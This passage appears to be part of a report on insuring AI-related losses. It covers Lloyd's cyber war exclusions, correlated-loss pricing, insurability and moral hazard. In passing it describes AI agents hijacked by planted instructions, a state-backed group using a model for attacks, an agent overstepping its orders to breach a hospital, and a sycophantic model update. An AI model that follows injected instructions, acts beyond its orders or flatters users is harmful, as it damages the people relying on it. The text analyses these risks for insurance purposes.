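- LMA 5564 is the strictest. The 2023 text, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes every cyber operation, however small.
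- LMA 5565 excludes operations that are part of a war or that seriously harm a state. *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* covers the rest up to special limits, and if nobody fills in the amounts, it covers none of them.
- LMA 5566, or *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, has the same exclusions but no special limits for smaller operations.
- LMA 5567 is the most generous. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* also restores cover for computers outside the seriously harmed state, unless the operation was part of a war.

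Under the 2023 texts, a cyber operation takes place when a state, or someone it directs or controls, uses a computer system to disrupt another system or to copy, delete, alter or destroy information. A state is "impacted" if the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service, such as health services, utilities or financial institutions. The size of the policyholder's own loss does not affect whether a state is impacted.

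Each 2023 clause comes in two versions. Under the A version, the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have about who was responsible, which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. B versions, such as LMA 5567B, leave out attribution. An insurer that uses one must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to handle attribution, according to the association's index, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), but the clause doesn't give the policyholder that explanation.

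The 2021 texts had harsher rules on attribution. Under the original LMA 5567, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing an attack was the view of the government where the affected computer was located. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and it paid nothing in the meantime. After NotPetya, the British and American governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia, and a hospital that had lost its records could run out of money in that time.

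The association also required a closer link between the attack and the excluded loss. The 2021 clauses excluded any loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" a cyber operation, nearly the same phrase that later helped the Nord Stream insurers. The 2023 versions exclude only "that part of" a loss "arising from" a cyber operation, though they keep "directly or indirectly" for war. The new texts are wider in one respect, because their definition of a cyber operation includes copying information. The old definition did not mention copying, so an insurer would have struggled to apply it to espionage.

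### Did a state do it?

Suppose 1,900 of the deployers are in the United States and the other 100, all logistics firms, are in Britain. Each has a cyber policy that would cover its $10 million loss in full if the war exclusion didn't apply. The American government links the attackers to a foreign state, while the British government believes they are an ordinary criminal gang.

The insurers would have little trouble showing that the attackers used a computer system. The definition includes software, so it covers the hijacked agent as well as the attackers' own machines. Showing that a state directed or controlled the attackers is much harder. A government statement that a group has "links" to a foreign state doesn't establish that the state gave the orders. The group's members may be sympathisers, or criminals whom the state tolerates because they attack its enemies.

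Under the A version, the insurer has the burden of proof. One government's accusation and the other's disagreement are both evidence, but neither is decisive by itself, and there is no rule about how much weight each deserves. Under the 2021 wording, the American view would have been the primary factor for American hospitals and the British view for British firms, so the same attack could have been classified as a state operation in the United States and a crime in Britain.

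Other insurers have different rules for attributing an attack. Under Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), attribution by the government of the impacted state comes first. If that government hasn't attributed the attack, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. Mula reports in *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy* that some policies refer to findings by the FBI or by the intelligence agencies of the G7 countries. A large company that buys cover in layers can end up with several of these rules. Araullo (2026) reports in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* that the broker Marsh has seen clients with five or more war exclusions in one programme. If a hospital has $5 million of cover under LMA 5567 and another $5 million above it under LMA 5564, a small state-backed attack could leave it with only half its cover.

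### Was the harm large enough?

If the insurers prove that a state was responsible, LMA 5564 excludes the deletions without further proof. Under the other three clauses, if there is no war, the insurers must also show a major detrimental impact on a state.

The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If 900 of the deployers are American hospitals, the attack hit roughly 15 percent of the country's hospitals, and an insurer could seriously argue that it disrupted an essential service badly enough to affect the country's functioning. The hospitals would reply that patients went elsewhere, doctors kept paper notes and the government carried on as usual. Simmons & Simmons consider stopping a country from functioning a high threshold, and they ask how long an impairment must last. The clauses set a somewhat lower threshold, but they don't specify how many hospitals or patients must be affected,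 or for how many days.

Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 probably fell below the threshold. *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate* (Snape, 2026) reports that they affected more than 30 community systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Water supply is an essential service, but several utilities switched to manual operation, and officials said that drinking water was safe. Federal authorities suspected Iranian hackers but had not confirmed it.

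This threshold makes one hospital's cover depend on what happens to the others. If the attackers had reached 20 hospitals, each could have claimed its $10 million under LMA 5566 or 5567, but because they reached 900, perhaps none can. The threshold is hard on a hospital whose own loss is the same either way, but it is deliberate, since an insurer can pay for 20 hospitals more easily than for 900.

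### Where is the computer?

Even if the United States counts as an impacted state, LMA 5567 should protect the British logistics firms, because their computers are in a country that the attack did not seriously harm. The protection is less clear if a firm in Leeds uses an AI agent that runs in a data centre in Virginia and stores the firm's records there. The clause restores cover for effects on a computer system "not physically located in an impacted state". The insurer would say that the affected system was in Virginia. The firm would point to its own computers in Leeds, which were also useless without the records. A company that rents its AI through the internet may not know where the computers running it are.

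The policyholder also loses this protection if the operation was part of a war. Under LMA 5567, Merck could have argued that NotPetya seriously harmed Ukraine and that its own computers in New Jersey were outside the affected state. Its insurers would have answered that the attack was part of Russia's war in Ukraine, in which case the location of Merck's computers would not have mattered. The new wording might therefore have changed the result of the case, or only shifted the dispute to whether the attack was part of the war.

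### Does the model's defect matter?

The attack can still count as a cyber operation even though the planted instructions would have failed without the provider's flawed update. The definition depends on who used a computer system and for what purpose, and it has no exception for attacks that succeed because of bad software. The clauses also apply "notwithstanding any provision to the contrary", so the claim could still be excluded even if the policy promises elsewhere to cover AI errors.

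The hospital could still argue about causation, because none of the 2023 clauses has wording that excludes a loss regardless of other causes. The ordinary rules for concurrent causes therefore remain relevant, and under them the hospital would probably lose in England and might win in Washington State. It could also rely on the words "that part of" a loss. If its logs show that the update alone deleted a tenth of the records, it should still recover about $1 million. The words give no rule for whether or how to divide the loss of records that only the combination destroyed.

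If the insurers overcome all these objections, the 2,000 deployers would together recover the following amounts for an attack outside a war. The figures assume that the special limit under LMA 5565 is $1 million per operation and that the British firms' computers are in Britain.

| Clause | If the attack seriously harmed the United States | If it seriously harmed no state |
|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | Nothing | Nothing |
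| LMA 5565 | Nothing | $2 billion |
| LMA 5566 | Nothing | $20 billion |
| LMA 5567 | $1 billion | $20 billion |

All four clauses leave the full $20 billion covered if the insurers can't prove that a state was behind the attack, and exclude all of it if they prove that the attack was part of a war.

### States, criminals and accidents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made a handful of important decisions.

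The clauses apply in much the same way even if an AI model does a large share of the work. A state that directs a model to steal data is using a computer system to copy information, as it would be with older software. An organisation with LMA 5564 in its policy could therefore have no cover for the theft. Under LMA 5566 or 5567 the theft would probably be covered, because stealing data from a few organisations rarely has a major impact on a whole country, although a theft from a defence agency might. Rosanes expects cyber policies to cover the intrusions behind the August charges against Iranian hackers because they fall below the same threshold. To refuse a claim under any of these clauses, the insurer would need evidence of state control. Anthropic's assessment would be part of that evidence, but it is a company's opinion about its own customer, and a policyholder could demand to see what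 it is based on.

The case is harder if the AI goes beyond its instructions. Suppose a state tells an agent to steal files from one bank, and the agent breaks into a hospital on the way without being told to. The hospital could argue that no state directed or controlled that part of the attack. The insurer would reply that the hospital's loss still arose from the operation against the bank. The insurer has the better argument, since a state that releases malware rarely chooses every computer the malware reaches.

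If criminals use the same model in the same way, none of the clauses applies, even if the attack causes $20 billion of damage. AI could make it harder to tell criminal attacks from government ones. Investigators sometimes treat a very skilful attack as a sign that a government was involved. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If criminals get access to models like that, skill will be weaker evidence of a government's involvement, and insurers will have more trouble meeting their burden of proof.

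A clause about states also shouldn't apply when an AI system causes harm with no hostile person behind it. If the flawed update had wiped the records by itself, the war exclusion would be irrelevant. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise is an odder case because the institute is part of a government. If the maintainer had accepted the agent's malicious code and a company had lost its data, an insurer with LMA 5564 in its policy could argue that a state had used a computer system to destroy information. The 2021 definition required the target to be "of or in another state", but the 2023 version dropped those words, so the insurer could make this argument even if the company was British. The insurer should still lose, because the institute was testing the agent, and a court that reads exclusions narrowly would be unlikely to call an accident during a test a state cyber operation.

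### Stryker and the Iran conflict

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 11 an attack wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices with 56,000 employees. A group called Handala claimed credit, described the attack as retaliation, and said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems. The attack stopped ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, according to MedTech Dive.

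Attribution moved much faster than it had after NotPetya. On the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). Eight days later, the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites used by Iran's intelligence ministry, one of which it said the ministry had used to claim credit for an attack on a medical technology firm. SecurityWeek took this as confirmation of the link between Handala and the ministry, but four days after the announcement Araullo wrote that the government had made no formal determination. Both descriptions are defensible, because the department said that the ministry claimed credit for the attack, not that it carried it out. An insurer would call the statement an official attribution, and a policyholder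 would stress that difference.

Araullo and Rosanes concentrate on the threshold of serious harm, which an attack on one company seldom reaches. Stryker's sales still grew by 2.6 percent that quarter, and the country's health service kept working. But the threshold doesn't matter if the attack was part of a war, and the United States and Iran were in armed conflict by March 11. An insurer would therefore rely on the timing and on Handala's talk of retaliation. Lockton expects the exclusion to be a real risk for a weapons manufacturer attacked by a warring state, but not for a drinks manufacturer. Stryker is between the two, since it makes hospital equipment but has a $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense.

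A claim by Stryker is unlikely to settle the question, because the company does not appear to have had cyber insurance, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026). Its customers might have claims, because some cyber policies cover income that a hospital loses when a supplier's systems fail, though many limit this to technology suppliers. Mula suggests that an American hospital could rely on wording like that in LMA 5567 because its computers are not in Iran, "the impacted state". This looks like a mistake, because the impacted state is the one that suffers the serious harm. If the attack seriously harmed any country, it was the United States.

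Physical attacks on data centres could also leave users of AI without cover. Mula reports that Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. If a British logistics firm's AI agent had been running in one of them, the firm's loss would have arisen "directly or indirectly" from a war. None of the model clauses would have restored cover, however far the firm was from the fighting.

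The conflict has so far led to warnings about these exclusions but, it seems, no public lawsuit over one. In November 2026 investigators were examining whether Iran was behind cyberattacks on 50 ships. *Iran probed over cyberattacks on 50 ships, raising coverage gap questions* (Rosanes, 2026) describes gaps between marine, cyber and war policies. A shipowner could hold all three and find that each insurer attributes the loss to a cause that one of the others should cover.

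### Is the attacker's identity a sensible test?

The case for the exclusions is that a state can set out to damage a whole economy, and no private insurer can pay for that. The insurer that covers 200 of the deployers would owe $2 billion for the deletions. If that bankrupted the insurer, customers with unrelated claims might not be paid either. Turk's bulletin argues that state-backed attacks may be designed to cause widespread failure, so insurers should cover them only in a controlled and measurable way. On this view, LMA 5567 is a reasonable compromise because it still covers ordinary state espionage and sabotage.

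Critics object that policyholders can't control or predict what decides their claims. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* argues that cover now depends more on who attacked and in what context than on the technical details. A hospital with excellent security can lose its cover because of an intelligence report it will never see. Governments also have diplomatic reasons to delay or hurry an accusation. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) says that none of the original clauses is very friendly to policyholders, except in leaving the burden of proof on the insurer.

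The 2023 changes partly address this criticism by no longer letting an insurer withhold payment just because a government is still deciding. Payment will probably still be delayed while the insurer gathers evidence. Simmons & Simmons suggest an insurer may pay the immediate costs of responding to an attack while reserving its right to refuse the rest. This would help a hospital hire experts to restore its records, but wouldn't replace a month's lost income.

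The more serious weakness is that the attacker's identity is a poor predictor of the size of the loss. Turk acknowledges that not every state-backed attack threatens the whole market and that other events can. A criminal gang, or the flawed update alone, could cause the same $20 billion loss, and a war exclusion would not protect insurers from either. If insurers want to avoid paying thousands of customers at once, a limit on widespread events would do this more directly, whoever caused them. Chubb already has a separate endorsement for such events. Such a limit would reduce what a hospital could recover after an ordinary criminal attack, but the hospital would know the amount when it bought the policy.

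## Can insurers price a rare loss that hits many policyholders at once?

An insurer can protect itself from the deletions by limiting its payout for widespread events, but this leaves deployers with most of the loss. It could instead cover the full loss and charge a premium high enough to pay for it. That premium depends partly on how often the deletions are likely to happen, but mostly on whether they would hit every deployer in the same year.

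### What a premium pays for

A premium has to cover three costs:

Premium = expected loss + expenses + (yearly cost of capital × capital held)

The expected loss is the average yearly claim, counting the years with no claim. Expenses include staff, brokers' commissions and claims handling. Capital is money the insurer holds beyond its expected claims so it can still pay claims in a bad year. The insurer's owners could have invested that money elsewhere, so they want a return on it.

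A bad year is often defined as one with total claims so high that they are expected only once in 200 years. Britain's regulator used the same standard when it told insurers to test their cyber losses. This level of claims is the 99.5th percentile, meaning that total claims stay at or below it in 99.5 percent of years.

Suppose one insurer sells each of the 2,000 deployers a policy with a $10 million limit, and each deployer has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the full $10 million. On average, 20 deployers claim each year, for expected claims of $200 million. If the losses are independent, like house fires in different towns, no more than about 32 deployers claim in 199 years out of 200, which puts the 99.5th percentile at about $320 million. To cover that amount, the insurer needs $120 million of capital above its expected claims. If capital costs 10 percent a year, this adds $12 million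 a year, or $6,000 per policy.

Now suppose all the deployers use the same model, and in any year either all of them lose their records or none does. Each still has a 1 percent chance of a loss, and the expected total is still $200 million. But claims now total $20 billion in one year out of 100, so the 99.5th percentile is $20 billion.

| | Independent losses | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly claims | $200 million | $200 million |
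| 99.5th percentile | About $320 million | $20 billion |
| Capital above expected claims | $120 million | $19.8 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $12 million | $1.98 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | About $106,000 | About $1.09 million |

The premium rises tenfold even though no deployer has become more likely to suffer a loss. The lower premium is about 1 percent of the policy limit, which is within the 0.3 to 3 percent that Trout gives as typical for technology E&O, though above the 0.05 to 0.5 percent he gives for cyber insurance. The higher premium is about 11 percent, and he calls anything above 10 percent exorbitant. In a survey cited by CSIS, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10 percent more for explicit cover of generative AI, but few of them were probably thinking of a tenfold increase.

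### Why more customers don't help

Insurers normally reduce their uncertainty by selling more policies. To see when this works, let σ² be the variance of the yearly loss on one policy (a measure of how widely it varies), n the number of policies, and ρ the correlation between the losses on any two of them. The correlation is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the average loss per policy is then

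σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

As n grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, and an insurer with enough customers can predict its claims closely. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ² however many policies the insurer sells, so the average claim across 2,000 policies is as hard to predict as the claim on one.

Even a small correlation between policyholders' losses makes the average loss much harder to predict. In the example, the yearly loss on one policy has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about $995,000. For 2,000 independent policies, the standard deviation of the average loss is about $22,000. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about $102,000, and adding more customers could not bring it below $99,500.

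The $1.09 million premium is too high in one respect, because it assumes that the $19.8 billion of capital backs only these policies. Real insurers use the same capital to back hurricane, fire and car insurance, which are unlikely to produce their worst claims in the same year. Trout roughly estimates that American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital behind $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. A large reinsurer could therefore take some of the AI risk for a lower premium.

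AI losses may fit into such a mixture less well than hurricane losses do. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT was released. A catastrophic AI failure could therefore reduce the value of an insurer's investments just as claims arrive.

The one-in-200-year standard can also make the premium too low, because it leaves out rarer losses. Suppose the shared failure happens once in 1,000 years, and independent losses make up the rest of each deployer's 1 percent chance. The 99.5th percentile falls to about $300 million, because the shared failure is now too rare to affect it. The insurer could meet the standard, charge about $105,000 per policy, and still be unable to pay the $20 billion loss if the shared failure happened.

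### Where shared losses come from

Real losses would fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. How close they come to the second depends mostly on how many policyholders rely on the same suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind over 80 percent of business use. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new limit on insurability among the AI threats they studied. They regard the other hard cases as older problems, such as companies that lie about their products, or as design flaws that customers should fix before seeking insurance.

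Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss at one customer, but not a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

A provider can change the behaviour of many products at once without intending harm. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A provider can also create a shared risk by retiring a model that many businesses depend on, since they must all move to a replacement at about the same time.

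Accumulation risk comes from cloud companies and flaws in popular software built on AI models, as well as from the model providers. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. Security researchers also found a software flaw that could have leaked customer data from every company using Salesforce's Agentforce agents.

Changes in the law can also correlate losses. A single appeals court ruling that widens developers' liability could increase claims against thousands of companies that share no supplier. Trout and colleagues note that the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because insurers had not foreseen changes in legal doctrine. An insurer can't protect itself from this risk by choosing customers that use different models.

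Some features of the market reduce the danger. Each provider runs several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. These precautions work well against an outage but would do much less against the deletions, because a hospital that switched providers within the hour would still have lost its records. Frequent updates also remove old vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them widely, but the deletions were caused by the update itself.

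Trout and colleagues think that accumulation risk from AI is still low, or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly as businesses depend on a few providers for more important work. The evidence that the risk is low is mainly that no such loss has happened yet, which is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century.

### How large could the worst loss be?

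In the example so far, the policy limits cap the worst-case loss at $20 billion. The model provider's own liability has no such cap, so anyone insuring it must also estimate how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger.

Actuaries often describe rare, large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds a given size falls as a power of that size. Suppose the provider has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss above $1 billion. The chance of a loss above x billion dollars is then 1 percent × (1/x)^α. A smaller exponent α gives the distribution a heavier tail, which makes very large losses more likely.

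For three exponents, the table shows the expected cost to an insurer that agrees to pay the part of any loss between $1 billion and $20 billion. It also shows the premium if the insurer holds enough capital to cover losses up to the 99.5th percentile and that capital costs 10 percent a year.

| Exponent | Yearly chance of a loss above $20 billion | Expected yearly cost | Premium before expenses |
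|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | About $9.5 million | About $50 million |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | About $30 million | About $127 million |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 450 | About $69 million | About $362 million |

The provider causes a loss above $1 billion equally often in all three rows, yet the highest premium is seven times the lowest. An insurer can't use past claims to choose between them, because it would see only one such loss a century on average. Even if it had 100 years of records, AI from the start of the century would have little in common with AI at the end.

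Removing the $20 billion ceiling raises the expected cost only to $10 million if the exponent is 2, but makes it infinite if the exponent is 1 or less, in which case no premium would be enough on average. Real losses are finite, and a defendant can't pay more than it owns. In practice, the infinite result means that the average depends almost entirely on events far larger than any that have occurred.

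Such heavy tails can make diversification ineffective even when losses are independent. With an exponent of 0.5 and no limits on payouts, an insurer that doubles its number of policies roughly quadruples its loss in a bad year but only doubles its premium income. Trout and colleagues warn that AI losses could come to behave like this if insurers and developers do little to control the most extreme losses.

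A limit on the payout solves the problem for the insurer. Its expected cost is then finite for any exponent, whether the limit is $20 billion or the $50 million of today's largest standalone AI policies. The provider still bears the loss above the limit, and the victims bear whatever the provider cannot pay. The loss above the limit is also the hardest part to estimate.

### Is AI insurable by the industry's own criteria?

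The usual checklist for a new risk is the nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. *The Value of Insurance in a Changing Risk Landscape* (Geneva Association, 2023) explains them in plain terms. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI and found three to be the most serious obstacles: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what customers and insurers know. The table lists Berliner's nine criteria alongside the association's concerns.

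| Requirement | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses are independent and predictable | Nobody can easily tell whether failures are random |
| **The maximum loss is manageable** | Faulty AI-written code could disrupt many services at once |
| **The average loss is moderate** | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be expensive |
| Many policyholders face similar risks | Uses differ widely and loss data are scarce |
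| **Customers don't know far more than insurers** | Insurers struggle to verify how a business manages its AI |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Cover limits are acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| The cover suits public policy | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

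The ratings are structured expert opinion, and the Geneva Association calls them "inherently subjective". It concludes that insuring these risks is possible but will need new products and better modelling. It urges insurers to begin with scenarios and pilot schemes instead of waiting for perfect data. Leung and colleagues use a shorter version of Berliner's list that treats independence as a separate criterion. That seems better for AI, since a shared failure can ruin an insurer even if every individual claim is small.

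CSIS draws a harsher conclusion from the same assessment, arguing that generative AI has no stable average loss, so any premium is a guess. It cites an $812 (Canadian) loss over an Air Canada chatbot's false statement, a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, the $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all four to the same failure, a system confidently generating false content, but criminals made the Arup deepfake on purpose, and the Anthropic case was about copying books. An insurer would put these losses under several policies and price them separately. The wide range of losses is a good argument against selling one policy for "AI risk", but a much weaker one against insuring, say, a chatbot's false statements up to $5 million.

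The information problem is more serious. Suppose half the deployers are careful and have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss, while the careless half have a 1.5 percent chance. Their expected yearly losses are $50,000 and $150,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $100,000 plus its other costs. If the careful deployers leave because this is too much, the remaining customers cost the insurer $150,000 each, and it has to raise its price. Insurers call this adverse selection. It may already be happening, because in the Geneva Association's survey, businesses that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious failure showed more interest in insurance than others.

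Insurers have little information to help them prevent such losses. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers were opinions, since insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a Deloitte survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters may have picked better customers than average, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap between the two surveys.

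### Have insurers priced catastrophes before?

The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout concedes much of this but replies that insurers can still use rough indicators, such as a company's size and industry, and that they have successfully priced other rare disasters with little data.

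Nuclear power is his best example. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums for American plants that insurers were in effect expecting one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government study of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. The insurers' inspectors also rate each plant, and their ratings broadly agree with the nuclear regulator's.

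The premium formula is a reason for some caution about the 1981 result. In the deletion example, the premium was $1.09 million for a $10 million policy. Someone who ignored the cost of capital would conclude that the insurer expected a loss every nine years, when the true figure is once in 100 years. If the study did not fully allow for that cost, some of what looked like foresight by nuclear insurers was a charge for holding money in reserve. The plant ratings are better evidence of skill. Even so, nuclear insurers priced only the losses below their limits, and after inflation they have not substantially raised their maximum cover since 1957.

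Trout also thinks that insurers have priced cyber catastrophes fairly well. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and NotPetya caused about $3 billion. Cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year, below the 40 to 60 percent that insurers usually aim for. But Merck and Mondelez claimed for their NotPetya losses under property policies, so much of the damage from that attack did not appear in the cyber insurers' results. Trout notes that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes also kept cyber insurance profitable.

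Claims then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and cyber insurers had to raise their prices. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and he counts it as a failure to foresee pandemics. This is generous to the insurers, because criminals were still attacking computers, which is what cyber policies cover, and a model of cyber risk should allow for sudden changes in how people work.

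Life insurers had planned for pandemics for years and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Property insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Insurers did worst at pricing terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier insured event. Afterwards, the price per dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

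Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a catastrophe competently once they recognise that it could happen, but fail badly when they haven't considered it. This counters the claim that a risk without a claims history can't be priced at all. It is less useful as a forecast, because it is much easier to tell afterwards which risks insurers had recognised. Terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and American insurers barely reacted. By Trout's standard, insurers now recognise the risk of a flawed model update, but they probably don't recognise some failures among large populations of interacting agents.

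A profitable record also proves little about the rarest losses. An insurer might cover all 2,000 deployers for a shared failure with a 1 percent yearly chance, but charge only $106,000, the right price for independent losses. It would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. If it did, it would look better run than its competitors, and it could take customers from any that charged the right price for a shared failure.

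### Can tests of the model replace past claims?

Trout and colleagues think insurers should rely less on old claims because those claims involve models that businesses have already replaced. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. The researchers propose multiplying a failure's likely severity by its probability and the amount of use, then adjusting for the system's design, the industry, accumulation risk and the insurer's profit margin.

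Several of these numbers could come from tests. Performance evaluations run an agent on realistic work to measure how often it fails, and red teamers attack the system to see how much damage they can make it do. Model providers could supply data on how heavily each customer uses its agents. The insurer could also give a discount for stronger safeguards. For example, some defences against prompt injection keep an agent's instructions separate from the documents it reads, which rules out certain attacks, while others only look for suspicious text and can miss a clever attack.

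Insurers already price the risk of some AI errors. Munich Re uses a model's measured error rate to price its performance guarantees, according to the Geneva Association. This works because the errors are frequent enough to count. If a model misreads 2 percent of invoices, a test on a few thousand invoices is enough to estimate that rate.

Showing that a disaster is rare takes far more testing. Suppose each deployer's agent reads 100,000 documents a year, and the insurer wants to confirm that the yearly chance of a disastrous deletion is below 1 percent. The agent would have to fail on fewer than about one document in 10 million. To be 95 percent confident of that, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Automated tests might reach that number, but the calculation assumes that the test documents resemble the real ones, which is false when an attacker writes documents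 that the testers did not think of.

In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) treats developers' published tests as evidence of how agents can fail, but cautions that they can't replace experience of actual losses. Zhu recommends pricing from scenarios, mapping which customers depend on which suppliers, and limiting total exposure to each supplier. Cyber insurers used similar methods before they had many claims to study.

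These methods are more useful for the deletions than an error rate would be. In the earlier example, each deployer's own expected loss accounts for $100,000 of the $1.09 million premium. The other $990,000 comes from the chance that all of them fail together, which even the most thorough test of one hospital's agent doesn't reveal. Trout and colleagues account for this chance with the adjustment for accumulation risk, which they admit is the most uncertain number in their formula.

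Insurers could try to measure directly how many customers' AI agents would fail at once. Testers could place the same malicious instructions where hundreds of these agents, built on different models and with different safeguards, would read them, and count how many fail. If nearly all the agents that use one provider's model fail and the others don't, the insurer knows to treat the customers using that model as a single risk. These tests would show only how agents respond to attacks that somebody has already invented, but insurers can't learn even that from past claims before the first disaster.

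### How much cover could one company buy?

Even an insurer confident in its price may not have enough capital to cover the loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could offer a single firm at most about $20 billion of coverage for any kind of risk. He bases this on the largest existing property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators. Each is in the low billions of dollars, and a few companies hold several of them.

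That happens to equal the cost of the deletions, but no AI company could buy anything close to it today. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that if the law required the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, a few insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover. They would charge about 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. He expects nobody would sell much more than $500 million. A provider that bought $500 million of cover at 10 percent would pay $50 million a year and cover 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss.

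Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about insuring businesses that use AI agents. They believe companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, provided insurers pool their incident data and build better catastrophe models. But they also advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers. If insurers do this and the exclusion is still in place in 2030, a hospital could have a far larger AI policy that doesn't cover a provider's flawed update that wipes its records.

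## Does insurance make AI companies more careful?

A hospital that can claim $10 million from its insurer has less reason to stop an AI agent from wiping its records. Suppose that having staff approve the agent's actions costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent. This reduces losses by an average of $100,000 a year, so an uninsured hospital would keep the approval step. A hospital with full cover at a fixed premium would pay for the staff time and save nothing, so it would drop the step. Economists call this moral hazard.

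### How insurers try to restore care

With a retention of $1 million, the approval step saves the hospital $10,000 a year, which still doesn't justify the staff time. The retention would have to reach $6 million to justify it, and the hospital would then bear most of its own loss. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz therefore regard retentions as an absence of insurance, not a way to control policyholders. Trout replies that even small retentions can change behaviour more than one would expect from this arithmetic.

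The insurer could instead charge $100,000 less to hospitals that keep the step on. It would have to check, because a hospital could take the discount and then switch the step off. Some car insurers check by recording how their customers drive. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that the American drivers who agreed to this were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer still.

A condition of cover is simpler, because the insurer doesn't have to work out the right discount. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that doesn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require particular defences against prompt injection. An insurer may also refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the condition, but under a liability policy this could leave an injured patient without compensation.

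All of this costs the insurer money, so its effort depends on the size of the policy. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. A hospital with a $10 million policy is more likely to get just a questionnaire.

### When a company has less to lose than it can destroy

Even without insurance, a company may take too little care because it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell developed the standard model of this problem. If a company spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm H, society does best when x + p(x) × H is as small as possible. A company with assets A can't pay more than A, so when A is smaller than H, it minimises x + p(x) × A instead.

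Suppose a model provider has $20 billion of assets, and each year there is a 0.2 percent chance that its model causes a $100 billion catastrophe. Extra testing would cost $50 million a year and halve that chance. This would reduce society's expected losses by $100 million a year, but the company's by only $20 million, because the company can't lose more than its $20 billion. The company therefore declines, since the testing would pay for itself only if the company had at least $50 billion to lose.

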